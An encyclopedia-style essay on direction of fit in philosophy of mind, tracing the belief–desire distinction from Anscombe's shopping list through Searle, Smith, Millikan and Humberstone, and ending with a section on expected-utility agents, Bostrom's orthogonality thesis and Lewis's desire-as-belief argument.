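# Direction of fit: how beliefs differ from desires, and what follows for the goals of AI systems

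## Anscombe's shopping list and the two directions

Direction of fit is a term from the philosophy of mind and language for whether a representation or the world is at fault, or has to change, when the two do not match. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge when there is none has a false belief and should give it up. If they want there to be milk in the fridge, nothing is wrong with the desire, and the remedy is to buy some. Philosophers use the distinction to tell beliefs from desires, and some also use it in an argument about what moves people to act. That argument matters for artificial intelligence because it bears on whether a system that became better at finding out what is true would pursue different goals as a result.

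The usual illustration comes from section 32 of *Intention*, by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list, which expresses his intention if he wrote it himself and works as an order if his wife wrote it. A detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose his wife wrote "butter" on the list and the man comes home with margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he would hardly fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. But if the man bought margarine and the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in the record, and the detective should cross out the word.

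If nobody makes a mistake, the shopper's list and the detective's record can be word for word the same, and a stranger could not tell from reading them which was which. If another shopper found the record and bought what was on it, it would become a shopping list without any change to the words. The difference shows only when the paper and the basket don't match. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), the detective then amends his list, while the shopper amends the contents of the basket.

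Anscombe blames the shopper's performance only when the mismatch between his list and his purchases is, by itself, what makes the mistake. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, points to another of her shoppers, who looks for shark tackle in Oxford and comes home without any because no shop there sells it. His purchases don't match what he set out to buy, but Anscombe would not say that he had made a mistake in performance. The detective's record, however, is wrong whenever it differs from what the man bought, even if the detective has a good excuse.

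Anscombe also gives an example without a list. Someone says to himself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. His statement is false, but the mistake is in his action.

### How the phrase got its meaning

Anscombe does not use the phrase "direction of fit" in her discussion, though it was already in print with another sense. In *How to talk*, Austin (1953) imagined a very simple speech situation and used "direction of fit", together with a second notion he called "onus of match", to separate several types of assertion, including identifying, instancing and stating. The direction concerned naming, not orders or intentions. A speaker may have an item and look for a name to fit it, or have a name and look for an item to fit it. Something closer to the present idea was in circulation by the 1960s, since Laitinen, in *Against representations with two directions of fit*, cites Bernard Williams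 as reporting in 1966 that the line of argument was familiar.

John Searle applied Austin's phrase "direction of fit" to Anscombe's example in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. Searle says he wrote the paper in the summer of 1971 and that a slow editor delayed its publication until 1975. An illocutionary act is what a person does in saying something, such as stating, ordering, promising or apologising. The paper lists twelve ways in which these acts differ, and direction of fit is the second. In Searle's version of the story, the list contains beans, butter, bacon and bread. If the detective gets home and realises that the man bought pork chops instead of bacon, he can correct his list by replacing "bacon" with "pork chops". If the shopper's wife points out the same thing to him, he can't correct his mistake by changing the list. Statements, descriptions and explanations are like the detective's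 list, so Searle gives them the word-to-world direction. Requests, commands, vows and promises are like the shopper's list and have the world-to-word direction.

Searle wanted to base his whole classification on this contrast but found that he could not. A promise and a request have the same direction, but someone making a promise commits to doing something, while someone making a request tries to get the hearer to do it. He also accepted that declarations such as "You're fired", which become true when the right person utters them, have both directions. Apologies and congratulations, he thought, have neither, because they take the facts for granted. Laitinen objects to the idea of a double direction because if words and world both had to change whenever they didn't match, each would change to fit what the other had been, and they still wouldn't match.

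Two books extended the distinction from speech to the mind. One was Mark Platts's *Ways of Meaning* (1979), in a passage that *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* (Law 2007) quotes at length. On Platts's account, beliefs aim at truth, falsity is a decisive failing in a belief, and people should discard false ones. Desires aim at realisation, and if what someone wants has not come about, that alone is neither a failing in the desire nor a reason to drop it. Put "crudely", the world should change to fit the desire. But Platts had doubts about the contrast. As Frost notes, he worried that all desires involve elements of belief. A person who wants to move to the coast, for example, presumably thinks that life there would be pleasant, which could be false. If every desire involves belief in this way, the contrast may not divide mental states cleanly into two kinds.

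Searle (1983) then made direction of fit one of the foundations of his general theory of the mind in *Intentionality*. His reason was that speaking is one use of the mind's more basic capacity to relate a creature to the world, so a theory of language has to rest on a theory of mind. He explained direction of fit in terms of responsibility. When a belief turns out wrong, the belief is at fault, and the believer can correct the situation by changing it. But when someone fails to carry out an intention, changing the intention doesn't correct the failure. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, repeats a more memorable analogy of Searle's. Cinderella in a shoe shop takes her foot as given and looks for a shoe to fit it, whereas the prince takes the shoe as given and looks for a foot.

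Anscombe wrote about intentions and orders, and Platts and Searle either added desires to these or replaced them with desires. The change matters because a desire can go unfulfilled without anyone making a mistake. Frost gives the example of a man who has a passing, unwelcome desire to kill someone out of curiosity and does nothing about it. He could make a mistake in performance only if he decided to act on the desire. For this and other reasons, Frost holds that the whole later literature has misread Anscombe. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, likewise reads her book as an account of what it is to do something on purpose, not as a theory of a type of mental state. Whoever is right about Anscombe, the contrast between belief and desire that later philosophers argue over comes from Platts and Searle, and it has to be defended without appealing to her authority.

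### The two directions defined

A belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that there is butter in the house. Both match the world if there is butter in the house and fail to match it if there is none, but they differ in what follows from a mismatch.

A state, such as a belief, has the **mind-to-world** direction of fit if the state is at fault and ought to change when it does not match the world. A state, such as a desire or an intention, has the **world-to-mind** direction if a mismatch is no fault in the state and any change called for is a change in the world.

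"Mind-to-world" is short for "mind to fit world", but the labels mislead people because this one sounds like a direction of causation, from the mind outwards. The causation usually runs the other way. Butter in the fridge causes a person who looks to believe that it is there. Lloyd Humberstone proposed "thetic" for mind-to-world and "telic" for world-to-mind in 1992, partly to avoid this confusion.

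A belief is *true* when it matches the world, and a desire is *satisfied* when the world matches it. Some writers, including Searle, also call beliefs satisfied, which is harmless as long as nobody calls desires true. The desire for butter is not false when the fridge is empty, and it does not become true when someone buys butter. A satisfied desire may still have been a bad one to have, since people sometimes regret getting what they wanted. Learning that a belief is false counts against the belief, whereas learning that a desire is unsatisfied shows only that there may be something to do.

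Desires and intentions have the same direction of fit, but they differ in how the world must come to match them. Kissine takes this point from Searle. If I want a glass of water, my desire is satisfied once I get one, whoever brings it. An intention, however, has to bring about the thing intended. If I intend to raise my arm and somebody hoists it with a rope and pulley, my intention has not been carried out, even though my arm has gone up.

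### Why it rains differently on two people

Two neighbours hear the same forecast and believe that it will rain this afternoon. One wants to keep dry, so she cancels her walk. The other wants her seedlings watered, so she carries the trays out of the greenhouse onto the lawn. They share the belief but act differently because they want different things. A change in belief can also change what someone does while her desire stays the same. If the second neighbour hears a corrected forecast of sunshine, she still wants her seedlings watered, but she leaves the trays where they are and fills a watering can.

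On the belief–desire account of action, a desire sets an end, and the desire and a belief about how to reach that end together produce the action. Sinhababu puts it more exactly: a desire is necessary for action, and no mental states are necessary beyond a desire and a belief about means to the end. The Humean theory of motivation is the view that beliefs alone never move an agent to act and that a separate desire is always needed. It is named after David Hume, who wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions".

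The rain case fits the Humean theory but does not prove it. It shows that this belief about the weather leaves open what to do, but other beliefs might not. Philosophers usually have moral beliefs in mind. A woman who judges that she ought to visit a sick friend seems to have a view about how things are, which could be mistaken, and she also seems to be moved to go. Perhaps her judgement is a single state that is both a belief and a motive to act. Philosophers call such a supposed state a *besire*. If besires exist, the Humean theory is false, and examples about the weather cannot rule them out.

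Direction of fit offers the Humean a general argument. Law, who thinks that it fails, sets it out in four steps:

1. Cognitive states, such as belief and knowledge, have the mind-to-world direction of fit.
2. Motivating states have the world-to-mind direction.
3. No single state has both directions.
4. So no cognitive state is a motivating state.

The reasoning is valid. A state that was both cognitive and motivating would have one direction by the first step and the other by the second, but by the third, nothing has both. The first two steps are also hard to dispute, partly because they are close to definitions. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, "desire" in these debates often means any state that motivates, and philosophers often define such states by their world-to-mind direction. In that broad sense, a grim sense of duty counts as a desire, and "nobody acts without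 a desire" is a very weak claim. The Humean needs the desire to be a *separate* state from the belief, and only the third step supports that. Law reports that critics of the argument mostly target that step.

The conclusion is narrower than it may seem. Humeans, as Law points out, can accept that someone who comes to believe the building is on fire will at once want to get out and warn the others. They accept that a belief and a motive can be so tightly linked that the person could hardly separate them, but they deny that the link is necessary. The argument also doesn't show that reasoning from beliefs could never *produce* a new desire, since a belief might cause a desire without being one. Sinhababu's version of the Humean theory rules this out with a further claim, that reasoning can change a desire as its conclusion only if another desire is among the premises. That claim needs its own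 defence, and it is closer than the argument's conclusion to the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

As for the third step, whether a single state could have both directions depends on what it means to have a direction, and Searle says little about that. He treats the notion as primitive, meaning that it can't be analysed in other terms. Kissine complains that "responsibility" is only a metaphor. Suppose one person believes that it will rain tomorrow, another wants it to, and tomorrow is dry. In both cases the world doesn't match what the state of mind represents, and a metaphor isn't enough to explain why the fault lies with the belief in the first case and with the world in the second.

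## What makes a state a belief or a desire: the proposed definitions and their critics

If "fault" and "responsibility" are only metaphors, a description of what beliefs and desires do might replace them. Smith made the most widely cited attempt at one in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and kept it in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He compares how a belief and a desire with the same content, *p*, respond to a perception that contradicts it. A belief that *p* tends to go out of existence when the person has a perception with the content that not *p*. A desire that *p* tends to endure, and it disposes the person to bring it about that *p*. Suppose someone believes there is milk in the fridge and also wants there to be. When they open the fridge and see none, they stop believing it is there, but they still want it there and go to the shop to buy some.

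The definition mentions only causes and effects, with no "ought". Smith used it to support the third step of the Humean argument, that no single state has both directions of fit. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, reports that Smith called such a state "plain incoherent" because it would tend both to vanish and to endure given the same perception.

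### Stubborn beliefs and fickle desires

Some beliefs survive contrary perceptions. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) describes Fred, who is sure that it will not rain. He sees enormous black clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain, but he stays sure. It would be odd to conclude that he merely wishes for dry weather. Similarly, Jim is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance to the contrary would change his mind. The paper also gives an example of a desire that bad news removes, as it might remove a belief. Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but stops wanting them to win once they start losing. She really does want them to win while she supports them.

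Smith wrote only that beliefs *tend* to disappear when perception contradicts them, so an exception like Fred may not be a serious problem. His confidence could be sustaining a belief that the clouds would otherwise remove. Jim is harder to explain this way, because no perception puts even slight pressure on his belief. For desires that are hard to fit to his definition, Smith suggested that a person who desires *p* will be willing to buy tickets in a lottery with *p* as the prize. Sobel and Copp reply that this doesn't help with Sue, who wants her team to beat its opponents, not to be given the victory as a lottery prize.

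In Frost's example, an ordinary man wants his car to be red now, looks at it and sees that it isn't. He tends to lose that desire, because he sees that he can't have what he wanted. He may at once start wanting the car to be red soon, but that is a different desire.

The word "perception" is a bigger problem for Smith's definition than any of these cases. Saying that a woman perceives *that* the road is wet implies that she believes it is wet, so using the word in this sense would define belief in terms of belief. Smith therefore wrote of a perception *with the content* that the road is wet, which she could have while thinking it an illusion. But drivers often see what look like puddles on hot, dry roads, and experienced drivers have no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. The appearance would shift a driver's belief only if she took it to be accurate, which is itself a belief.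 Sobel and Copp therefore argue that the definition is circular if the perception is or involves a belief, and gives the wrong results if it is a mere appearance.

They also consider leaving the contradicting state unspecified, so that a belief that *p* is any state that gives way to some state with the content that not *p*. This definition would wrongly count some intentions and desires as beliefs. An intention to visit Paris tends to give way to a new desire not to visit, and a desire to see Paris may give way to a settled contentment with not having seen it.

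How much the circularity matters depends on what the definition is for. A belief that the road is dry tends to disappear when the person comes to believe it is wet, while a desire for a dry road does not. Someone who can already identify a person's beliefs learns something from this about how beliefs behave. But Smith was trying to say what a desire is, and a circular answer would not help with an animal or a machine whose states nobody has yet sorted into beliefs and desires.

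### Besires, hopes and the dance of the honeybee

Even if Smith could repair his definition, it would not rule out besires. (The word comes from a 1987 essay by J. E. J. Altham, according to *A State of Besire* (2021).) On his definition, a belief is disposed to disappear when the person has a contrary perception, while a desire is disposed to persist despite that perception and to move the person to act. A single state can't be disposed both to disappear and to persist, but Frost points out that it could be disposed both to disappear and to move the person to act. Such a state could prompt action for years if no contrary perception came along.

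Such a state would still be strange if both dispositions concerned the same content, because a person who believes that the fridge is full has no reason to fill it. Bromwich answers that the contents can differ. A woman who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she found a decisive reason to think it false. The belief also disposes her to be faithful and to condemn adulterers, but not to make adultery wrong. Bromwich agrees with Smith that a state with both directions of fit towards the same content would be incoherent, but a defender of besires doesn't need such a state.

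Smith also argues from depression, which he says can leave someone's moral outlook intact while removing their motivation. A woman who judges that she ought to visit her sick friend may keep that judgement but lose all motivation to go, which would be impossible if the judgement and the motive were one state. Bromwich objects that Smith assumes the judgement is intact, although clinical studies find that depression also distorts thinking. This is a fair complaint about Smith's evidence, but a tendency to see oneself and the future too darkly is not the same as ceasing to believe that one ought to visit a friend. A single clear case of someone who keeps the belief and loses the motive would be enough for Smith. Bromwich's objection succeeds only if every apparent case involves some failure of judgement, which seems unlikely.

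*A State of Besire* uses hope as an everyday example. A self-published novelist whose book has sold 20 copies hopes to win the Nobel Prize in Literature. His hope is groundless, as a belief could be, but a mere desire for the prize would not be. The hope will tend to vanish once he hears the result, but until then it can survive strong evidence that he won't win. Hope is also not simply a belief added to a desire. Vera and Alex each get a lottery ticket for their birthday. Both would like to win and think it possible but unlikely. Alex hopes to win and keeps thinking about what he would buy, while Vera thinks the odds are too poor to get her hopes up.

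The argument relies on a looser test than Smith's. A state is belief-like if it tends to vanish given evidence that not *p*, and desire-like if it tends to persist given such evidence, and the evidence can be conclusive in one case and inconclusive in the other. Fred's belief about the weather would pass both halves of the test, since it persists despite the clouds and would presumably vanish if he got soaked. The test is too easy to pass, because it counts an ordinary stubborn belief as a besire. Besides, the dispute about moral motivation is over whether a *belief* can motivate someone, and the novelist doesn't have to believe that he will win.

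Simpler creatures provide better examples of representations that both describe the world and direct behavior. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, names these after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where the nectar is and where to go. A hen's food call is appropriate only if there is food where she is, and its function is to bring the chicks there. Millikan assumes, reasonably, that the call produces the movement directly, without the chicks first having to form a belief that there is food, consult a desire to eat, and work out what to do.

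Millikan's definitions rely on a representation's proper function, which is whatever its type did in the past that explains why creatures kept reproducing it. A representation is *directive* if its function is to guide its user into bringing about what it represents. It is *descriptive* if its users can perform their own functions in the normal way only when what it represents is the case. Desires can be directive even if most go unfulfilled, just as blinking can have the function of keeping things out of the eye even though most blinks keep nothing out. These definitions avoid the question of what a perception does to a belief, but they make a state's kind depend on its history.

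The hen's call has two contents, roughly "there is food here" and "come here and eat", so it is not a counterexample to the claim that nothing can have both directions towards a single content. But it isn't a combination of a belief and a desire. Reports and goals are useless without each other, so a creature that keeps them apart must also be able to reason from both to an action. Millikan concludes that two-way representations like the hen's call are more primitive. On this view, belief–desire separation, the division of an agent into one part that represents how things are and another that represents what to bring about, is a more demanding design that not every agent must have. She also thinks human intentions are probably two-way representations, because an intention to leave at noon both directs a person's action and describes a future they can plan around.

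### Intentions about one's own beliefs

Humberstone, in the 1992 article that introduced "thetic" and "telic", looked for the difference in what people intend regarding their own beliefs and desires. Frost sets out the two formulas, in which B*p* means "I believe that *p*", W*p* means "I want *p*", and the slash means "given that":

- Belief: Intend(not-B*p* / not-*p*), or "I intend, given that *p* is false, not to believe it."
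- Desire: Intend(*p* / W*p*), or "I intend, given that I want *p*, that *p* come about."

These are *higher-order* intentions because they concern the person's own attitudes. My state counts as a belief that the shop is open partly because I intend not to believe this if the shop is shut. If it is shut, my belief is at fault because it fails a standard I set myself.

People also have unwanted desires. A man who is giving up smoking may want a cigarette without intending to smoke one, but the formula requires that intention. Humberstone saw the problem and replied that "intend" was the wrong word because it implies too much commitment, but he didn't supply a better one. He had already ruled out "desire" and "value" for the formula about belief, because a false belief might be wonderful to have and still be a mistake. The formula therefore needs an attitude that sets a standard without committing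 anyone to it, and it isn't clear that people have such an attitude.

The account is also circular, since intention is itself a world-to-mind state. Humberstone acknowledged this too. Sobel and Copp note that when he discussed a similar worry about Smith's definition, he denied that it was an attempt to analyse belief. Likewise, his own formulas could truly describe how belief, desire and intention are related without defining any of them independently of the others. But his group of world-to-mind states includes intentions, so every intention would seem to need a further intention behind it, endlessly. The formulas also require a dog that believes its owner is home to have an intention about that belief. Frost suggests replacing "Intend" with "Standard", which leaves open where the standard comes from and turns the account into a claim about norms.

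### Reasons to change one's mind, reasons to change the world

Gregory (2012) gives an account of this sort in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, on which beliefs are states that we have reason to change in light of the world, and desires are states that give us reason to change the world. More exactly, for a state to be a desire that *p* is for it to give the person, if *p* is not so, a "subjective reason" to make it so. This is, roughly, something that counts in favour of an action from the person's own point of view. Paar quotes this version in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, which applies the idea to theories that define value by the attitudes it calls for.

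This definition handles several of the earlier cases. Fred has reason to reconsider when he sees the clouds, whether or not he does, and the man who wants a cigarette may have some reason to smoke and much better reasons not to. Frost doubts that all desires supply reasons, and the passing wish to kill out of curiosity doesn't obviously supply one. Frost also suspects another circularity. If we already understand how reasons for action differ from reasons for belief, we don't need direction of fit to explain the difference. If we don't understand it, using the word "reason" in the definition won't help.

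Sobel and Copp raised a more general objection to normative accounts eleven years before Gregory's article. They agree that different norms apply to belief and desire, but think that the norms apply *because* one state is a belief and the other a desire. Some non-moral difference between murders and other killings makes only the murders wrong. Likewise, if beliefs ought to track the world and desires need not, something about beliefs must already enable them to track it. Saying that beliefs ought to be true while desires need only be satisfied doesn't help, because the difference between being true and being satisfied is what the account has to explain.

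Gregory argues that his view escapes two of Sobel and Copp's objections. A defender could add that some things consist largely of norms, as being in debt is mainly a matter of what one ought to pay. But a person is in debt because of something that happened, such as a loan, and Sobel and Copp could ask what similarly explains the norms that apply to someone with a desire. Gregory's definition could be correct about every desire without answering that question.

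### Why the directions are not mirror images

Frost argues, in the 2012 thesis and again in a 2014 article, that no single relation underlies the two directions of fit. If there were one, it would be "ought to fit", so that the mind ought to fit the world in the case of belief and the world ought to fit the mind in the case of desire. The claim about belief is reasonable, since every false belief is mistaken, however useful it may be. To test the claim about desire, Frost imagines someone who can no longer get into last year's jeans and complains that they *ought* to fit. As a judgement on the jeans this is petulant, because jeans can't find out what their owner wants and adjust themselves. The demand makes sense only if it falls on the person who acts, since that person could meet it.

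The two halves also differ in how widely they apply. Every belief can be assessed as true or false, but the shopper who found no shark tackle made no purchase to assess. And a belief can be about anything, including whether 2 + 2 = 4, whereas an intention is an intention to *do* something. A theorist could restore the symmetry by allowing world-to-mind states to have any content, but would then lose the connection with action that made them interesting.

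A causal definition also faces counterexamples. J. David Velleman proposed that the things beliefs represent cause the beliefs, while choices cause the things they represent. Frost replies that believing a relationship isn't working can help end it, and that tomorrow's rain does not cause today's belief that it will rain.

Frost reads Anscombe's shopping list example as comparing a state (the belief that the detective's record expresses) with an event (the shopper's performance). On this reading, each can be a mistake by its own standard, so the natural counterpart of belief is action rather than desire.

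The philosopher Timothy Williamson's attempts to treat knowledge and action as mirror images show how hard it is to find a place for desire. *Refitting the Mirrors*, by Miracchi and Carter, recounts that he first paired knowledge with action and belief with desire, then replaced desire with intention and moved desire to belief's side, as a belief that something is good. Miracchi and Carter think the whole arrangement is mistaken, because attitudes and purposeful activities alike face demands in both directions of fit. For instance, someone comforting a friend is trying to change how the friend feels but also has to respond to how the friend is.

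If Frost is right, a false belief is still a mistake and an unfulfilled desire still need not be one, but no single relation explains both facts. Smith himself, in the notes to his 1994 book, preferred to speak directly of patterns of dispositions. Sobel and Copp likewise leave room for *functionalism*, the view that mental states are what they are because of what they do, if it distinguishes beliefs from desires by many broad differences in their roles. Those roles could include which inferences a state supports and how it changes the rest of a person's state of mind.

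Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, shows how inference can separate beliefs from desires. A person who believes that the office door is shut, and that Professor Smith is away if it is shut, can validly conclude that Smith is away. The desire that the door be shut supports no such conclusion. But someone who merely assumes or fantasises that the door is shut can draw the same inference, so the test does not separate beliefs from assumptions or fantasies. A test for belief would have to add other roles, such as responding to evidence.

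Ward (2026) proposes that a directive state, such as a desire, helps to explain how a system reaches a particular outcome when conditions inside or around it vary. The state's contribution must also be separable from any one piece of behaviour. A desire for milk easily qualifies, since it can lead a person to go to the shop, ask a neighbour or make a phone call. The hen's call might not qualify if all it does is make chicks run to her.

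Whichever roles matter, the Humean can no longer use the quick argument from direction of fit. If being a belief and being a desire each consist in a cluster of roles, a single state might have some roles from each, and no definition rules this out in advance. The Humean can still argue that the two sets of roles usually belong to separate states in human beings, and people who keep their moral beliefs when depression takes away their motivation would be evidence for that. But that would be a finding about humans, and other agents might work differently.

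## Whether greater intelligence would change an AI's goals

An engineer does not have to settle what beliefs and desires are in order to design an agent that keeps the two apart. Decision theory supplies a design. The agent has a probability function, P, for how likely it takes each outcome to be, and a utility function, U, for how much it wants each one. The expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × U(*s*)

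where the sum runs over every possible outcome *s*. The agent chooses the act with the highest total. This is belief–desire separation in its formal version. If an agent gives a probability of 0.9 to things that happen only half the time, the fault is in P. If the world is full of things to which it gives a low utility, that alone is no fault in U. There may be other things wrong with U. Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a woman in an abusive relationship whose behaviour fits her strong desire to please her partner. Her utilities describe what she wants, even though she ought to want something else.

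Suppose two agents are deciding whether to open a paperclip factory. They agree that the probability of paperclips being made is 0.9 if the factory opens and 0.1 if it stays shut, since somebody else might make some. One agent values paperclips at +1, the other at −1, and both value having none at 0.

| | Open the factory | Keep it shut |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that values paperclips at +1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
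| Agent that values paperclips at −1 | 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 | 0.1 × −1 = −0.1 |

The agent that likes paperclips opens the factory and the other keeps it shut, although they agree about every fact. If both then learn that the factory has run out of wire, and that a well-stocked rival will take over its orders if it stays shut, the probability of getting paperclips by opening the factory swaps with the probability of getting them by keeping it shut. The agent that likes paperclips then keeps the factory shut, and the other opens it.

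The formula is a rule for choosing, and it doesn't specify where U comes from or whether U changes in response to this new information. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote the philosopher Vassend's remark that the formal theory would equally allow an agent to update its utilities and leave its probabilities alone.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. On this view, a brilliant agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

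Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers would call certain goals irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain next Wednesday. Bostrom takes no view on whether this is irrational. The man could still be superb at planning, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays, and that would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

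A few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible or would not last. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal in memory, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis that also excludes impossibly complex goals, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe.

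The thesis is about which agents are possible, so it doesn't imply that a particular AI would keep its goals as it became more intelligent. Armstrong expressly sets aside the question of how intelligence and goals might change over time. Bostrom argues separately that an agent that wants paperclips has a reason to protect that goal, because it can expect fewer paperclips if its later self stops wanting them. He allows for exceptions. If other agents could inspect its goals and would only deal with an agent that valued keeping its word for its own sake, it might adopt that as a new final goal. It might also delete part of its utility function that took a lot of storage and hardly ever made a difference. In these cases the agent changes its goals because doing so serves its present goals, not because it has discovered that they were false.

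One possible objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe that causing suffering is wrong, and that this belief would move it to stop. If the Humean theory is true and beliefs alone never move an agent to act, the agent could hold the belief and have no desire to act on it. The quick argument for the Humean theory from direction of fit fails, but Bostrom doesn't need the theory, because he describes three ways his thesis could hold even if some beliefs motivate agents on their own.

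An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. An AI could believe that it ought to spare a forest, have some motivation to spare it, and clear it anyway because it wants the land more. This is possible unless moral beliefs always override competing desires, which they plainly don't in people.

An agent might also be highly intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate. Müller and Cannon doubt this, since great skill at getting things done seems to require understanding people, their intentions and their ethical reflections. An AI that negotiates with a trade union needs to predict which offers the members will find unfair, but it can do that without any view on whether an offer *is* unfair, much as an atheist can predict what a bishop will say about baptism.

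A system might also be so unlike a human that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire. Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis would hold for such a system if it could be built to pursue any final goal. But that condition assumes most of what he wants to show, so this possibility adds little to his argument.

The orthogonality thesis, then, depends very little on direction of fit. One workable design is enough to show that a combination of intelligence and goals is possible, and the expected-utility agent seems to be such a design, at least in principle. Armstrong points out that if programmers write the utility function in as a separate part, the thesis is trivially true of that AI, because they could have written in any other function. He adds that many agents, including neural networks and humans, have no such clear and separate part. The thesis needs other arguments for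 those agents. Direction of fit is a way to distinguish an agent's beliefs from its desires, if it has both, but this distinction doesn't show that the desires would persist if the beliefs improved.

### Is wanting something just believing that it is good?

A critic could accept the expected-utility formula but deny that U is independent of belief. Perhaps the utility of an outcome is the same thing as the agent's opinion of how good it is. In that case, anyone who learned more about what is good would come to want different things, and an AI might too. In *Desire as Belief* (1988), David Lewis argued that a simple version of this view contradicts decision theory.

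Let A be a proposition, such as that the town will build a new bridge, and let A* be the proposition that A is good. In the simple version goodness is all or nothing, and values run from 0 to 1. The value that a rational woman gives to A always equals the probability that she gives to A*:

V(A) = P(A*)

Lewis also relied on a premise known as Invariance. Learning that A is true does not change how much a person values A, so if she hears that the bridge is going ahead, she should value it exactly as much as before. The argument then takes four steps:

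1. Before she hears the news, V(A) = P(A*).
2. After she hears it, the value she gives to A is P(A* given A), since the view still applies and she has updated her probabilities.
3. By Invariance, her value for A is the same before and after.
4. So P(A* given A) = P(A*).

A and A* must be independent, so news that the town will build the bridge can't be evidence about whether building it is good. This has to be true whatever else she has learned, because the view covers every rational state of opinion.

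But independence is easily lost. Suppose she treats A and A* as independent and gives each a probability of 1/2, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. A reliable friend then tells her only that at least one of A and A* is true.

| | Before | After learning "A or A*" |
|---|---|---|
| A and A* | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A but not A* | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A* but not A | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 |

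P(A*) rises to 2/3, because A* is true in two of the three cases that remain. P(A* given A) stays at 1/2, because A* is true in one of the two remaining cases where the town builds the bridge. On the simple view, she now values the bridge at 2/3 but would value it at 1/2 if she learned that the town would build it, which violates Invariance. Lewis kept the standard rule for updating probabilities and rejected desire as belief.

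Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), give up Invariance instead. They show that it conflicts with Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Lewis himself was using. In Jeffrey's theory, on the usual reading, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. Take a statement that can't fail to be true, T, such as "either the town will build the bridge or it won't". Its value is an average:

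V(T) = V(A) × P(A) + V(not A) × P(not A)

Since T is never news, V(T) stays the same whatever she learns. As P(A) approaches 1, the second term shrinks to zero, so V(A) must approach V(T). Once she is certain of the bridge, being told about it again is no better than being told nothing. Learning that A is true therefore changes V(A), unless A was exactly as welcome as T beforehand.

This reply is good, but it doesn't rescue the simple view. Bradley and Stefánsson have their own counterexample to every version with only two levels of goodness, and it doesn't need Invariance. They instead defend versions with many levels. In one of these, which Broome (1991) proposed in *Desire, belief and expectation*, a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its *expected* goodness. If she thinks the bridge is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2, she should desire it to degree 6.

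Desire as belief does not by itself threaten the orthogonality thesis. Bradley and Stefánsson read it as a claim about what rationality requires, so a Humean can accept it and add that an agent might not meet the requirement. An AI that failed to meet it could still be very good at planning. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also distinguishes the claim that a rational agent's beliefs settle its desires from the claim that rational agents with the same starting probabilities and the same evidence must all desire the same things. If "good" can pick out something different for each agent, an AI might want paperclips because it believes they are good, and learning more would only help it to make them. To threaten the orthogonality thesis, a defender of desire as belief also has to claim that there is one standard of goodness for everyone and that sufficient intelligence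 would lead any agent to it.

### Gregory's version

Gregory's *Desire as Belief* (2021) defends the view in terms of reasons. On this account, to want to visit your father is to believe that you have a reason to visit him. Replacing goodness with reasons helps with Velleman's case of Satan, who wants what he takes to be evil. Satan doesn't think that evil is good, but presumably he thinks he has reasons to pursue it.

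Gregory's main argument combines the Humean claim that only desires motivate with a claim many of the Humeans' opponents make, that people's beliefs about their own reasons can motivate them. If both claims are true, those beliefs are desires. Gregory also argues that wanting a milkshake and believing that one has a reason to get one both count rationally in favour of getting it. We would expect this if the desire and the belief are the same state.

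In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory replies, much as Bromwich did, that one state can have both directions of fit because each concerns a different proposition. The state represents "I have a reason to visit my father" as true, and "I visit my father" as something to be made true.

Milona's review of the book includes a hard case for the view. A man who has been working in the hot sun sees a vat of creamy red paint that looks like a strawberry smoothie, and he feels strongly drawn to drink it. He knows it would taste awful and is convinced he has no reason to drink it. According to Gregory, if he wants to drink it, he also believes he has a reason to, which makes him wildly inconsistent. It seems more natural to say that he wants to drink it without believing he has a reason to. Gregory could reply that the man is only thirsty, and that thirst is a bodily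 feeling and not a desire, but the man is responding to how the paint looks as well as to his dry throat.

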